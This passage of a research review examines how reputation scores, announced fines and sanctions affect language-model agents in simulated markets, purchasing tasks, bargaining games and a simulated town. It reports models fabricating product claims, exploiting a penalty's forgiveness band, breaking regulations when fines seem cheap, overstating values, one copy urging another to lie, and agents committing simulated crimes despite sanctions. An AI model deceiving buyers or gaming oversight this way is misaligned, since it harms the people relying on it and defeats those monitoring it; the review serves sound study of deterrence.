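where $p_{\text{det}}$ is the chance that a misled buyer complains and $p_{\text{false}}$ is the chance that a satisfied one does. Each round, the marketplace updates the seller's score $r$, which runs from 0 to 1 and appears as a rating of up to five stars:

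$$r_{t+1} = r_t + \rho(1-r_t) - P, \qquad P = c\,(1+\lambda r_t)\max(0,\,D-\tau).$$

The term with $\rho$ lets the score recover over time, and $P$ is the penalty. The threshold $\tau$ creates a forgiveness band, because the seller receives no penalty for complaint rates below it.

Without the band, mistaken complaints would lower honest sellers' scores. Under a flat penalty of $cD$, an honest seller's score settles at $1 - c\,p_{\text{false}}/\rho$. For example, if $p_{\text{false}} = 0.05$, $c = 1$ and $\rho = 0.2$, the score is 0.75, or less than four stars. Yang and colleagues set $\tau$ at about 0.075, which is 1.5 times the rate of mistaken complaints.

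The band fully protects honest sellers only if complaint rates are steady. With 100 buyers and a 5% rate of mistaken complaints, chance alone would push an honest seller's complaint rate above 7.5% in about one round in eight.

The factor $1+\lambda r_t$ makes the penalty heavier for sellers with high scores. Yang and colleagues assume that buyers scrutinise trusted sellers less and so complain less often when misled. With $\lambda$ at about 3.6, the penalty for the same excess of complaints is 4.6 times as large for a seller with a perfect score as for one with a score of zero. The marketplace's designer can't measure this drop in scrutiny from complaints alone and has to assume a value for it.

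Setting $\tau$ also requires assuming that enough sellers are nearly honest, because the marketplace estimates the rate of mistaken complaints from the sellers with the fewest complaints. But in the researchers' own tests, models under competitive pressure had fabrication rates of 63–80% even after being told to be honest. If every seller behaved like that, the estimate would include complaints about real lies, and the band would be too wide.

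### How much can a seller hide in the band?

A perfectly calculating seller would fabricate just enough to bring its complaint rate up to $\tau$. Suppose a misled buyer complains with probability 0.3 and a satisfied one with probability 0.05. The complaint rate is then $0.05 + 0.25f$, which reaches 0.075 when $f = 0.10$. One in ten of the seller's added claims can be false without any loss of reputation. In general, if $m$ is the margin by which $\tau$ exceeds the rate of mistaken complaints, the hidden share is

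$$f^* = \frac{m\,p_{\text{false}}}{p_{\text{det}}-p_{\text{false}}} = \frac{0.5\times 0.05}{0.3-0.05} = 0.10.$$

At these complaint rates, Yang and colleagues report consumer harm of 0.088, meaning that 8.8% of buyers choose a listing they would have rejected had they seen only its true claims. Harm is 0.023 in their standard market, where misled buyers complain more often. If misled buyers complained only 7.5% of the time, every claim could be false without a penalty.

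Yang and colleagues also told language-model sellers about the band and instructed them to stay just inside it, without giving its exact width. The sellers failed, fabricating 47–77% of their added claims, and their scores collapsed. Consumer harm was 0.24–0.35, at least ten times what the perfect calculator would have caused. The band was therefore hard for these models to exploit, but their attempts still harmed buyers.

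### Did dishonest sellers improve or only lose business?

The falling score alone barely changed what sellers wrote. Yang and colleagues compared four versions of the same sellers over six rounds:

- sellers with no penalty and no note
- sellers with no penalty and a neutral note about reviewing their work
- sellers with the penalty and the neutral note
- sellers with the penalty and a note, sent after their score fell, blaming the drop on their latest change and telling them to reverse it

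Their instructions explained that sales depended on reputation, but not that false claims lowered it. The neutral note made almost no difference, with or without the penalty. So in the third group, the penalty protected buyers only by sending them to other sellers.

Sellers that received the pointed note did make fewer false claims. When the note stayed in place after the first drop in a seller's score, the share of false claims fell by 57 and 62 percentage points for the two models that fabricated most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two. When the note appeared only in rounds that followed a drop, sellers started fabricating again once their scores recovered.

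Yang and colleagues attribute the improvement to self-interest, because the note never mentions honesty and sellers without a penalty kept lying. The evidence seems to support this only partly. The note also tells the seller what to do, and no group received the note without the penalty, so some of the improvement may be obedience. A marketplace can also control its own scores more easily than it can control the prompts of sellers that belong to other companies.

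The researchers gave all sellers the pointed note when they compared their rule with alternatives. They ran markets of 30 sellers for five rounds, using four language models and real product catalogues. The rules differed in how much business a completely honest seller kept:

| Rule | Treatment of complaints | Honest seller's sales kept |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Ignores them | 100% |
| Flat penalty | Counts every complaint, at a fixed rate | 91% |
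| Moving average | Gives recent complaints more weight | 96% |
| Beta reputation | Averages over the seller's whole history | 96% |
| Cumulative sum | Penalises once excess complaints pass a threshold | 96% |
| New rule without the band | Counts every complaint, more heavily at high scores | 89% |
| New rule | Counts only complaints above the band, more heavily at high scores | 100% |

The new rule also had the lowest combined consumer harm and lost honest sales with all four models. But against sellers told to exploit the band, it did about as well as the moving average and Beta reputation. The cumulative-sum rule did worse, with harm of 0.52–0.71, because sellers could profit between alarms.

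### Ratings and gossip among language models

Ratings also do not prevent all cheating when language models are both the buyers and the sellers. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) ran such a market with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A seller earned 4 dollars on a high-quality product advertised honestly and 6 on a low-quality product advertised as high-quality. With public ratings alone, an average of 45.8 of 357 sales per run were deceptive. In a second market, sellers could also back a claim with a deposit of 8 dollars, which they lost if a buyer successfully challenged the claim. Deceptive sales fell to an average of 14.0 out of about 462 per run.

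The deposit deters cheating even when a seller has no future sales to lose. Cheating with a deposit earns $6 - 8p$ dollars on average, where $p$ is the chance of a successful challenge, so honest high-quality trade earns more once $p$ exceeds one in four. Sellers supplied more high-quality products in this market, so their conduct improved, beyond cheats losing customers. Lei and colleagues ran each market only five times. They had no market without ratings, so the experiment can't show how much the ratings deterred cheating.

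When the researchers questioned sellers before they acted, every seller in the ratings-only market planned to exploit the end of the game, when a bad rating no longer matters. Of the answers about starting again under a new identity, 63% showed an intention to do so. The simple model predicts both weaknesses, though the questions may have suggested some of the plans.

Gossip improved agents' conduct in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The researchers told language-model agents to pursue their own interests in a game where one agent can help another at a cost to itself. No pair meets twice, so the recipient can't return the help directly, but it can post a public message about the donor after each meeting. In theory, this can sustain cooperation if $\gamma \ge c/b$, where $c$ is the cost of helping and $b$ is the benefit to the recipient.

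Without gossip, six of the eight models never helped, and the other two helped in 8% and 36% of cases. With gossip, all eight helped in 60–100% of cases. Each agent made only four decisions as a donor, which left little chance to learn from being penalised, so the agents probably cooperated mainly because they expected others to read about them.

A further test supports this. When Zhu and colleagues lowered the discount factor $\gamma$ given to the agents, cooperation generally fell, especially in models trained to reason at length. Those models also mostly refused to cooperate when the game had a known end. The agents adjusted to a stated change in how much future losses mattered, which is closer to an explicit forecast than anything the pricing programs showed. However, they may also have recognised a textbook game from their training data.

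Cooperation also dropped sharply when agents could gossip only by posting a 0 or a 1 with no agreed meaning. This is the same coordination problem that the Q-learners failed to solve. Telling the agents that 1 was positive helped, but several models still cooperated less than they did when they could gossip in words.

Zhu and colleagues also added an agent that always defected. The others helped it less as reports about it spread, so it lost business, but it couldn't improve because its strategy was fixed. A reputation can exclude such an agent only if witnesses report what it does and others act on the reports. The reasoning models mostly criticised the defections they saw, while the chat models mostly posted neutral comments. *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions* (2026) likewise finds that current language models tend to be too forgiving as judges of reputation, and can fail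 to prevent exploitation in the long run.

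## Do language-model agents obey when a penalty is announced?

In the gossip experiment, language models seemed to respond to a penalty before anyone had imposed one. A more direct test is to state a penalty for breaking a rule in the prompt and see whether the agent obeys. Since the agent has never been fined, any change in its behaviour comes either from weighing the stated fine or from treating the text as guidance.

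### What should a fine do?

Becker predicts that violations fall as the expected penalty rises, and on this view the wording of the rule shouldn't matter. A rival view, associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler, is that people obey mainly because they accept the authority behind a rule as legitimate. If so, a clear command from such an authority should work even without a fine.

A fine may also backfire. Gneezy and Rustichini (1998), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied Israeli day-care centres where a teacher had to stay on when parents collected their children late. They counted late parents for four weeks, then introduced a fine for twelve weeks, and parents came late more often. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, restate the usual explanation that parents treated the fine as the price of extra care.

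### A purchasing agent with an expensive rule

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, tested these ideas on twelve language models. Each model played Penny, a purchasing assistant in a company's chat system, and recommended one of five vendors for toner cartridges. The cheapest vendor charged $2,800. The cheapest vendor with an ISO 14001 environmental certificate charged $5,200, took seven days to deliver instead of two, and had slightly worse reviews. The prompt mentioned a state regulation on purchases above $1,000, and a recommendation counted as compliant if the vendor had the certificate.

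The researchers worded the regulation as a command ("requires"), as a neutral notice that it existed, or as something optional. They combined each wording with no mention of enforcement or with one of three fines, and ran each combination 25 times per model. The models saw the fine and a phrase about the odds of an audit. The probabilities below are the researchers' own, for analysis only:

| Fine | Odds of an audit, as worded | Assumed probability | Expected fine | Probability at which the fine cancels the saving |
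|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2,400 | "unlikely but possible" | 0.2 | $480 | 1.00 |
| $4,800 | "possible" | 0.5 | $2,400 | 0.50 |
| $7,200 | "likely" | 0.8 | $5,760 | 0.33 |

Under the earlier deterrence condition, a company that cares only about money should break the rule whenever the expected fine is less than the $2,400 it saves by doing so. With the small fine, the company gains about $1,920 on average by breaking the rule. Even if a $2,400 fine were certain to be imposed, it would only cancel the saving.

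Averaged over the twelve models, compliance looked like this:

| Wording | No fine | Small fine | Medium fine | Large fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command | 98% | 84% | 95% | 99% |
| Neutral notice | 70% | 45% | 84% | 92% |
| Optional | 15% | 34% | 56% | 73% |

Individual models' overall compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%. Part of that range comes from trials with the optional wording, which explicitly allowed any vendor, so calling an uncertified choice a violation there seems odd. Without those trials, the range is about 55% to 99%.

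Ten of the twelve models always complied with a command that mentioned no fine. This fits the legitimacy view better than Becker's, although a model might infer that breaking a state regulation has unstated consequences. Small changes in wording also greatly affected some models' compliance. With no fine, Grok 4.1 Fast always complied when the regulation "expects" companies to use certified vendors, but only 8% of the time when it "recommends" that they do.

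### When does a small fine backfire?

When the prompt gave a command, Gemini 3 Flash complied 100% of the time. Its compliance fell to 34% when the prompt added the small, unlikely fine, but returned to 100% with the large, likely one. Gemma 4 31B's compliance fell from 100% to 48% and also recovered. Five other models stayed at 100% throughout, so Okamoto and colleagues overstate the result when they write that penalty information substantially reduces compliance in all the models they tested.

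The other five models dropped by 4 to 21 points, and each drop could be due to chance. With 25 trials, a model that complies every time could still have a true compliance rate of 87%, and one that complies 12 times could have a true rate from about 30% to 67%. Okamoto and colleagues therefore base their claims about individual models on rates pooled over many conditions.

When the rule was optional, each increase in the fine raised average compliance. This would be expected if a small fine works by weakening a sense of obligation, because a model told it may use any vendor feels little obligation in the first place.

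But the damage may come from the stated odds of being fined rather than from the fine itself, since the prompt always added the two together. The word "unlikely" could suggest to a model that the state hardly cares about the rule. *Law in Silico* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence for this. In the study, language models played 10,000 people, with incomes and backgrounds based on national statistics, and chose whether to commit crimes such as shoplifting. When the description implied that people rarely get in trouble, the simulated crime rate was much higher than when punishment wasn't mentioned, even though no fine was stated that the characters could treat as a price. Crime fell as the described punishment grew more severe, and it reached zero once serious consequences were likely. However, the models were imitating people, so they may have been reproducing what they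 had read about human crime.

A better test would vary the fine and the odds separately, for example by announcing a likely $2,400 fine or an unlikely audit with no fine. Under Becker's condition, a rare large fine and a frequent small one are equivalent if their expected values match, but learners may respond to them differently. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) used audits to train a model instead of announcing them in a prompt, and found that frequent small penalties worked better than rare severe ones with the same expected value.

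The drop under the neutral notice is harder to interpret. With the small fine, Kimi K2.5 went from 93% to 40% and Grok from 60% to 8%. But the version without a fine included the sentence "Legal wanted us to be aware", which the researchers left out when they added a fine, so some of the drop may come from losing that reminder. The command doesn't have this problem, because the researchers kept its original sentence and added the enforcement details after it.

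Okamoto and colleagues also varied the word for the penalty. With the medium amount, Gemini complied 64% of the time when the prompt used "fine" and 28% when it used "charge". This supports the idea of a fine as a price, but Gemini complied 60% of the time with "surcharge", which is an equally commercial word. The evidence is weak because there were only 25 trials per word.

### Are the models calculating?

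The models complied more when fines were larger and more likely, as Becker predicts. But they also complied more than a buyer who weighed only price, speed and expected fines would. At the medium level, the expected fine equals the saving from the cheap vendor, and the certified vendors are slower, so such a buyer should, if anything, prefer the cheap vendor. Yet average compliance was 95% under the command and 84% under the neutral notice.

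Another condition produced the opposite mistake. The researchers added a company policy that put cost first, told departments to include fines in the total cost, and allowed them to disregard a fine only if its expected cost was below the extra price of complying. The large fine's expected cost was well above that price, so following the policy meant buying from a certified vendor. Yet average compliance fell from 92% to 29%. Gemini and Gemma never complied, while GPT-OSS-120B still complied 88% of the time. Most models seem to have followed the general message that cost comes first without checking which vendor was cheaper once they included the fine.

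A colleague's message had an even stronger effect. When the colleague wrote that the delivery was urgent and that seven or eight days was too long, no model complied more than 9% of the time under the neutral notice with the small fine. The message effectively ruled out both certified vendors, so a model could comply only by refusing its user's request.

Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, found clearer signs of calculation when the prompt gave the expected penalty as a number. Two copies of a model divided 100 tokens. Each copy knew privately how much a token was worth to it, stated a value, and received

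$$\text{tokens}_i = 100\cdot\frac{s_i}{s_i+s_j},$$

where $s_i$ is the value it stated and $s_j$ is the value the other stated. Suppose your true value is 1 and the other agent honestly states 80. You get about 1 token if you are honest and 50 if you also claim 80. The researchers counted a lie whenever an agent overstated its value by more than 10%.

The announced expected penalty for misstating was 0, 80 or 250. A penalty of 80 cancelled the gain from lying in the most unequal pairs, and 250 made lying a net loss in every pair. At 250, all five reasoning models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, almost stopped lying. The sixth model, Llama 3.3 70B, lied in about one case in ten, and that rate barely changed even at 250.

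Llama was the only model in the test without a reasoning mode, which might explain why it ignored the penalty. But Kimi K2.5 responded strongly to fines in Okamoto and colleagues' experiment with its reasoning mode off. One model is too few to show whether reasoning makes the difference.

In one game, two copies of Claude Opus 4.7 played with the penalty set to zero. The copy with a true value of 1 reasoned that it had no mechanical incentive to report truthfully, and eventually claimed 80. The other copy, whose true value was 80, refused to state a lower number because that would be dishonest, even with no penalty. It then encouraged its partner to claim 80 because the lie would not be penalized. So a model can hold itself to a rule and still use the absence of a penalty to argue that another agent should break it.

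A plain instruction to be honest also worked, keeping the rate of lying below 5% on average across the three penalty levels, including the one where the prompt announced a penalty of zero. If announcing a weak penalty always led agents to think they could break a rule as long as they accepted the penalty, you would expect much more lying when the penalty was zero.

Zaman and colleagues conclude that stating an incentive in a prompt does little unless it changes the payoffs. In four other tasks, it made little difference whether the prompt offered points for success or told the model that nobody was tracking its performance. Those incentives were rewards, not penalties. A committee task with similar wording showed a clear effect, so the conclusion may be too broad. The bargaining penalty was also just text to the models, but it may have worked better because it was a number they could compare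 directly with what they stood to gain.

*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) supports this explanation. Models chose between a truthful report and several distorted ones under two audit policies, one that made hiding information profitable and one that made truthfulness profitable. When the prompt listed the expected payoff of every option, the models almost always picked the report with the highest one. When the prompt only described the policy, they chose the truthful report much less often, even where it was the most profitable option. Announcing a penalty can therefore fail because the model doesn't work out how the penalty changes its payoffs.

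Who pays the fine also matters, because AI agents don't value money or freedom by default, as *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out. Here the company pays, and Penny's instructions are to keep the company's costs down, so the fine influences the model only as far as the model tries to keep those costs down.

### Hearing that someone else was fined

A penalty can also influence agents that didn't receive it. Okamoto and colleagues tested this by adding a message about the company's Austin office to the purchase request. With the neutral notice and the small fine, average compliance changed as follows:

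| Message about the Austin office | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| No message | 45% |
| It used an uncertified vendor and had to pay a $4,800 fine | 80% |
| It used a certified vendor and passed an audit | 71% |
| It used an uncertified vendor, escaped an audit and saved about $2,400 | 30% |

News of the fine raised Grok's compliance from 8% to 92% and Gemini's from 12% to 80%. GLM 4.7 Flash, the least compliant model overall, hardly changed. News that the office had escaped an audit lowered compliance, but the drop was statistically significant in only two models.

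Besides reporting that a fine was imposed, the message gives the amount as $4,800, twice the figure in the regulation. It ends with a note that the legal department wants people to keep the case in mind, which comes close to an instruction. For a model that minimizes expected cost, a $4,800 fine would justify paying extra for a certified vendor only if an audit were more likely than not. One case at another office hardly justifies raising the estimated chance of an audit that far from "unlikely".

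The effect also doesn't seem to depend on anyone being punished. A message that the Austin office had complied and passed an audit worked almost as well. Both messages indicate that audits really happen and that the legal department cares about the result. To isolate the effect of the punishment, researchers could report an audit without its outcome, or send the legal department's reminder without the story.

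Publicity alone can have a similar effect. When the researchers told the models that local community groups were criticising companies without certified suppliers, average compliance reached 94% with no fine. The only possible penalty was a loss of reputation.

### How far do these results carry over?

Even when the models broke the rule, they usually mentioned it. In 96% of 6,743 violations, the response referred to the regulation, the audit or the fine, often to argue that the saving was worth the risk. That figure covers all the experiments, including those with pressure from managers and colleagues. In the basic trials, 7% to 27% of violations didn't mention the rule, depending on the model. The models also had no reason to hide anything in this task, because they were answering a colleague who had asked for advice.

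Ten of the twelve models have openly available weights. The researchers chose them because companies often prefer models they can customise and run themselves, but other models may behave differently. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) instructed 16 models to protect a company's profits in a scenario involving fraud and violence. Twelve followed criminal instructions in at least half of the experiments, while the other four, Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2, resisted. The experiment didn't vary a penalty, so we can't tell from it whether a small fine would make those four less resistant.

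Researchers disagree about how well a command works without a penalty in other tasks. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), telling language-model sellers to avoid collusion, without explaining how, lowered their prices to $1.03–1.05, close to cost and below the ordinary competitive price. But *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes an earlier study in which a prohibition in the prompt did not reduce collusion but an enforcement mechanism did. Telling agents about a rule may therefore be enough in one market but not in another, even when the rules are similar.

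The fines in Okamoto and colleagues' experiment were never collected. Most trials were single requests, and the longest conversations had two turns. A model that disregarded the fine therefore received no evidence about whether the stated odds were accurate, and it had no later purchase in which to act differently. In Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulated town, where penalties were imposed, most of the penalized agents offended again.

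Over repeated purchases, an agent might also adapt to the penalty in ways a single request can't show. In a simulation by Wang and colleagues, a language model played a company whose goal was to maximise profit at its workers' expense. When the law raised the fines for one kind of exploitation, the company recalculated the risk and moved to practices the law didn't yet cover.

*Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024) models an inspector who can't commit to a schedule and may respond to a higher fine by checking less often. If the fine doubles, half as many checks deter violations equally well, so the inspector can halve the checks and violations stay as common as before. An agent that read only the larger fine would overestimate its expected penalty.

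## Do language-model agents change after they have been penalised?

Announcing a fine can change what a language model does before anyone has paid it. Imposing the fine tests whether the agent responds to being penalised. In Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulated town, the agent that received nearly all the sanctions kept offending, usually again within an hour of game time. Results differ in other experiments, partly because their agents have different goals and partly because few of the experiments separate a penalty's effect on the offender from its effect on the other agents.

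### How a penalty can reach a model with fixed weights

A penalty can affect a model with fixed weights only through text still in its prompt or memory when it next faces the same choice. The agent must also be able to tell which act led to the penalty. If it sees only "balance: 310", it can't tell why it has less money than before. And the loss must count against a goal in the agent's instructions. An agent instructed only to start arguments has little reason to avoid a fine.

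A model can also read about a bad outcome and mostly ignore it. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, put models' earlier attempts at a task into the prompt, each with a score. This improved the models' performance, but they did almost as well when the researchers reversed the scores, giving the worst attempts the highest scores, or left the scores out.

In one test by Kwon and colleagues, a small model wrote new programs after seeing ten earlier ones. Seeing the ten without scores raised the share of new programs that matched one of them from 16% to 34%. The share that matched the lowest-scoring program rose from 0.7% to 3.1%, and adding the true scores lowered it only to 2.5%. A record of a past violation might likewise make an agent more likely to repeat it. The line "you threatened Mira and lost 210 points" is a warning, but it is also an example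 of threatening Mira. However, a low score for a program is not much like a fine, and the researchers tested only small and mid-sized models.

*Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) had concluded from similar improvements that language models can learn from numerical rewards in their context. Kwon and colleagues also found the improvement, but their results with altered scores suggest that the rewards contribute little to it.

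Giving the agent a longer memory may not help either. In a public goods game in *The Memory Curse* (2026), the model GPT-OSS-120B, with reasoning off, scored 1.43 when shown one past round and 1.04 when shown 80. Llama 3.3 70B scored 1.50 in both cases. A longer record shows the agent old acts of free-riding as well as old penalties.

### One offender in a town of ten

The ten agents of CoordX World ran on the same Grok model, but each had its own profile. The profiles came from Emergence World, an earlier simulation whose Grok town lost all ten inhabitants within four days. Each living agent took one turn per game hour and could use 39 tools for actions such as moving, talking, working and voting. Four of the tools were for committing crimes: punching, intimidation, theft and arson.

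Study 1 had no sanctions. Over three runs of each version, the town averaged 12.3 crimes per run with no enforcement, 8.7 when software signed and recorded every action but nobody used the record, and 0 when software blocked every crime. The runs with no enforcement ranged from 0 to 33 crimes, so the gap between the first two averages is weak evidence that recording reduced crime.

Study 2 added sanctions in two versions. In both, a victim or witness could report a crime at the police station. In the witness version, chance decided whether an accurate report counted as proven, at rates taken from Australian crime statistics, such as 49% for intimidation and 30% for a punch. In the other version, the signed record proved every accurate report. A proven report of intimidation took 210 points of Influence from the offender, and Influence determined how much an agent earned at work. The prompt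 told agents how enforcement worked in their town. Each version ran five times, for three game days per run:

| Version | Crimes by Anchor | Crimes by the other nine | All crimes | Proven reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 152 | 39 | 191 | 0 |
| Sanctions, witness proof | 249 | 18 | 267 | 17 |
| Sanctions, certain proof | 251 | 9 | 260 | 11 |
| Refusal of every crime | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

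Anchor is the agent instructed in its profile to "manufacture productive conflict", including through "physical confrontations". The other nine agents committed fewer crimes in the towns with sanctions, but Anchor committed so many more that the total rose. Anchor's increase could be due to chance, since individual runs where proof was certain had from 2 to 123 crimes.

Study 2 also barely tested sanctions. Agents had to walk to the police station to report a crime. They reported only 16% of crimes in the witness version, which left about three sanctions per run, and 4% in the other version, which left about two.

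### What the offender did next

In Study 3, agents could report a crime from anywhere, and they reported about a third of crimes. The ten runs, each two game days long, produced 57 sanctions, 54 of them against Anchor. After 49 of the 57, the sanctioned agent committed another crime, a median of one game hour later. Seven of the other eight sanctions came in the last two hours of a run, when the agent had little time left to offend again.

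Anchor committed 233 crimes in 480 game hours, or about one every two hours, so it would probably have offended soon after almost any moment, whether or not it had just been penalised. Its quick return to crime after penalties rules out a lasting stop but does not rule out a modest slowdown.

In the witness version, chance decided which accurate reports led to a sanction, so it can be used to check whether sanctions slowed Anchor down. If they did, Anchor should have waited longer after an accurate report that led to a sanction than after one that did not. The run logs published by Hyland-Wood and colleagues should make this comparison possible.

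Anchor seems to have noticed that others reported it. In its written reasoning, it treated a report as more of the conflict its profile told it to create, rather than as a loss. Some extra runs in Study 2 suggest that agents cared little about Influence. When the researchers removed the effects of Influence, crime fell in three of six pairs of runs and rose in the other three. If Anchor wasn't committing crimes to gain Influence, there is little reason to expect that losing Influence would stop it.

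But the penalty was also too weak to deter an agent that wanted only Influence. As calculated earlier, agents reported so few crimes that the expected loss from an act of intimidation was smaller than the 80 points it gained, even with certain proof. A fairer test would raise the penalty until the expected loss exceeded the gain, or tell Anchor to accumulate Influence and leave the penalty unchanged.

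Anchor's behaviour is hard to generalise to other agents because only three of the 57 sanctions went to anyone else, too few to tell whether an agent with an ordinary profile would have stopped. Every agent ran on Grok, without a reasoning mode, and Hyland-Wood and colleagues chose that model because its town had been the most violent in the original simulation. Each version ran only five times.

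The researchers also have a stake in the result. Two of them designed the protocol that signs the record, and all three designed the type system that blocks crimes. They registered their hypotheses in advance, reported every run and published the data, which limits how far this interest could have affected the results, but it could still have influenced the design. Before Study 2, they set the gain from crime at the lowest of three values that produced at least ten crimes per game day without enforcement. A larger gain makes sanctions less effective, but it doesn't change whether a check blocks a crime.

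### Did refusal change the agents?

Refusing crimes protected the victims, but it didn't reliably make agents stop trying. In Study 1, agents made 87 attempts in the three runs with refusal, compared with about 37 crimes in the three runs without enforcement. In Study 2, they made 37 attempts with refusal, compared with 191 crimes without enforcement. Anchor made 109 of the 124 refused attempts, and nothing in these results suggests that it would have held back if the check had been switched off.

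Prevention also did better than punishment in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), which simulated a market of 18 agents. In one version, an agent could anonymously spend 1 unit to take 3 from any other agent. In another, it could pay 1 unit to file a complaint with a court, which took 5 from a guilty defendant and gave the victim 3. Hyland-Wood and colleagues report that both versions did worse than one with a mediator that guaranteed both sides of a trade. That guarantee protects the buyer regardless of what cheats learn from punishment.

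Hyland-Wood and colleagues didn't measure how much useful work a strict check would block. Refusal also depends on whoever runs the check, and their fourth study examined what happens when the checker is dishonest.

### Groups that could punish but rarely did

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let language models choose whether to be subject to sanctions, a choice the agents in the CoordX towns didn't have. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. In each round, every agent joined one of two groups and put up to 20 tokens into its group's pot, which the game multiplied by 1.6 and split equally among the members. In one group, members could then spend tokens to reward or punish one another. Each token spent on a reward gave the target one token, and each token spent on punishment took three away.

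If all seven agents join the group with sanctions, an agent gains about 15.4 tokens by keeping all 20 of its tokens instead of contributing them. If each of the other six spent just one token to punish it, it would lose 18 tokens and end up worse off than if it had contributed.

The researchers compared the models with people in an earlier experiment by Gürerk and colleagues. Free riders here are agents that contributed 5 tokens or fewer:

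| Player | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Free riders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% by the end | 1.66 | Close to 0% by the end |
| *Models without extended reasoning* | | | | |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0.50 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0.00 | 0% |
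| *Reasoning models* | | | | |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 70% | 0.88 | 30% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 43% | 0.22 | 7% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 0.08 | 51% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 0.60 | 69% |

GPT-4o agents punished far less often than they rewarded, and none of them free-rode, so they can't have learned to contribute mainly from being punished. They may have contributed because others could punish them, because others rewarded them, or because the model tends to cooperate anyway.

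Some of the agents' written reasoning fits the first explanation. One o1-mini agent in the group without sanctions contributed nothing, reasoning that the group had no way to enforce cooperation. A Llama agent gave all 20 tokens partly because this might influence how others rewarded or punished it. But o3-mini agents at medium effort always chose the group with sanctions and still contributed around half their tokens in every round.

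Since the agents chose their own groups, the study can't show that sanctions made them contribute. A model that tends to contribute may also tend to join the group with sanctions. Assigning agents to groups at random would separate the effect of sanctions from this tendency. Letting agents recognise one another across rounds would also help. The game reshuffled their names every round, so an agent could see that somebody had free-ridden in round 4 but couldn't tell whether the same agent did it again in round 5.

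Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that better reasoning doesn't necessarily lead to cooperation and may undermine it. The only reasoning models they tested were early ones from OpenAI, in the first months of 2025, so the result may not hold for later models. They also ran two of the five reasoning set-ups only once each.

### Adding punishment to the same game

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) reports a more direct test, in which the same small open models played in groups of four with and without punishment. Punishment again took three points from the target for each point spent. It lowered final contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, in one case by 53% of the most an agent could give. In human groups, the option to punish usually raises contributions.

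Contributions fell more in models that spent more on punishment ($\rho = -0.84$). Two Qwen3 models never punished, and their contributions didn't change. Causation could run in either direction, because agents may also punish more when contributions fall.

Some models also had almost no room to contribute more. Without punishment, people typically start by contributing about half of what they have and end at about 15%, so punishment can stop a decline. Seven of the 11 models with complete results contributed more in the last round than in the first, even without punishment. Four ended at 97% or more, so punishment could do little in those groups except reduce contributions.

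In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), six sizes of Qwen 2.5 ended the game contributing between 8 and 16 of their 20 tokens without punishment, so they had room to give more. Adding punishment instead lowered final contributions at every size, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens. People in comparable experiments gave about 12 more tokens with punishment than without it.

At three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment. In terms of the deterrence condition, compliant agents were then more likely to be penalised than violators, so punishment gave agents a reason to contribute less. The largest model punished low contributors more, but its contributions still fell by half a token. Teo warns that this targeting pattern varied with the prompt's wording and needs replication.

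The agents may also have found it hard to tell what the punishment was for. Teo's published example prompts list what every player contributed in each past round and how much the agent earned, but have no separate entry for punishment. If agents in the punishment version saw the same format, they had to infer from their lower earnings that somebody had punished them, and then guess why.

### Punishment around a shared lake

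In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied agents that fish in a shared lake. The fish grow back between rounds, but overfishing can empty the lake. The group sets a limit on each agent's catch, and agents can give up some of their own earnings to punish those that exceed it.

The researchers first ran the simulation with simple rule-following agents. When they switched off punishment after 15 rounds, overfishing increased and the stock collapsed sooner. But these agents had no way to reason about a fine. They changed mainly by copying agents that earned more. Agent $i$ copies agent $k$ with probability

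$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\delta(\bar P_k-\bar P_i)}},$$

where $\bar P$ is an agent's recent average payoff and $\delta$ determines how much payoff differences matter. Suppose an overfisher and its neighbour earn the same, so each copies the other with probability 50% when they compare results. If fines lower the overfisher's average payoff by 10 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the neighbour copies it only 27% of the time, while the overfisher copies the neighbour 73% of the time. The penalty changes both agents, although neither has to know that there was a penalty.

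The language-model agents had to use text instead. They read about their own results and those of a few others, decided whom to punish, and voted on a shared rule in words. The prompt didn't explain how their actions affected their payoffs, so they had to work this out from the results.

Gupta and colleagues let the language models punish in every version of the test, so they can't say how much punishment contributed to how long groups lasted. They removed information about others' success, the shared rule, or both. Groups with neither lasted 16 rounds on average, compared with 21 overall. Groups that started with selfish instructions lasted 38 rounds when they had a shared rule but no information about others' success, so the rule seems to have helped them.

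### Effects on offenders and onlookers

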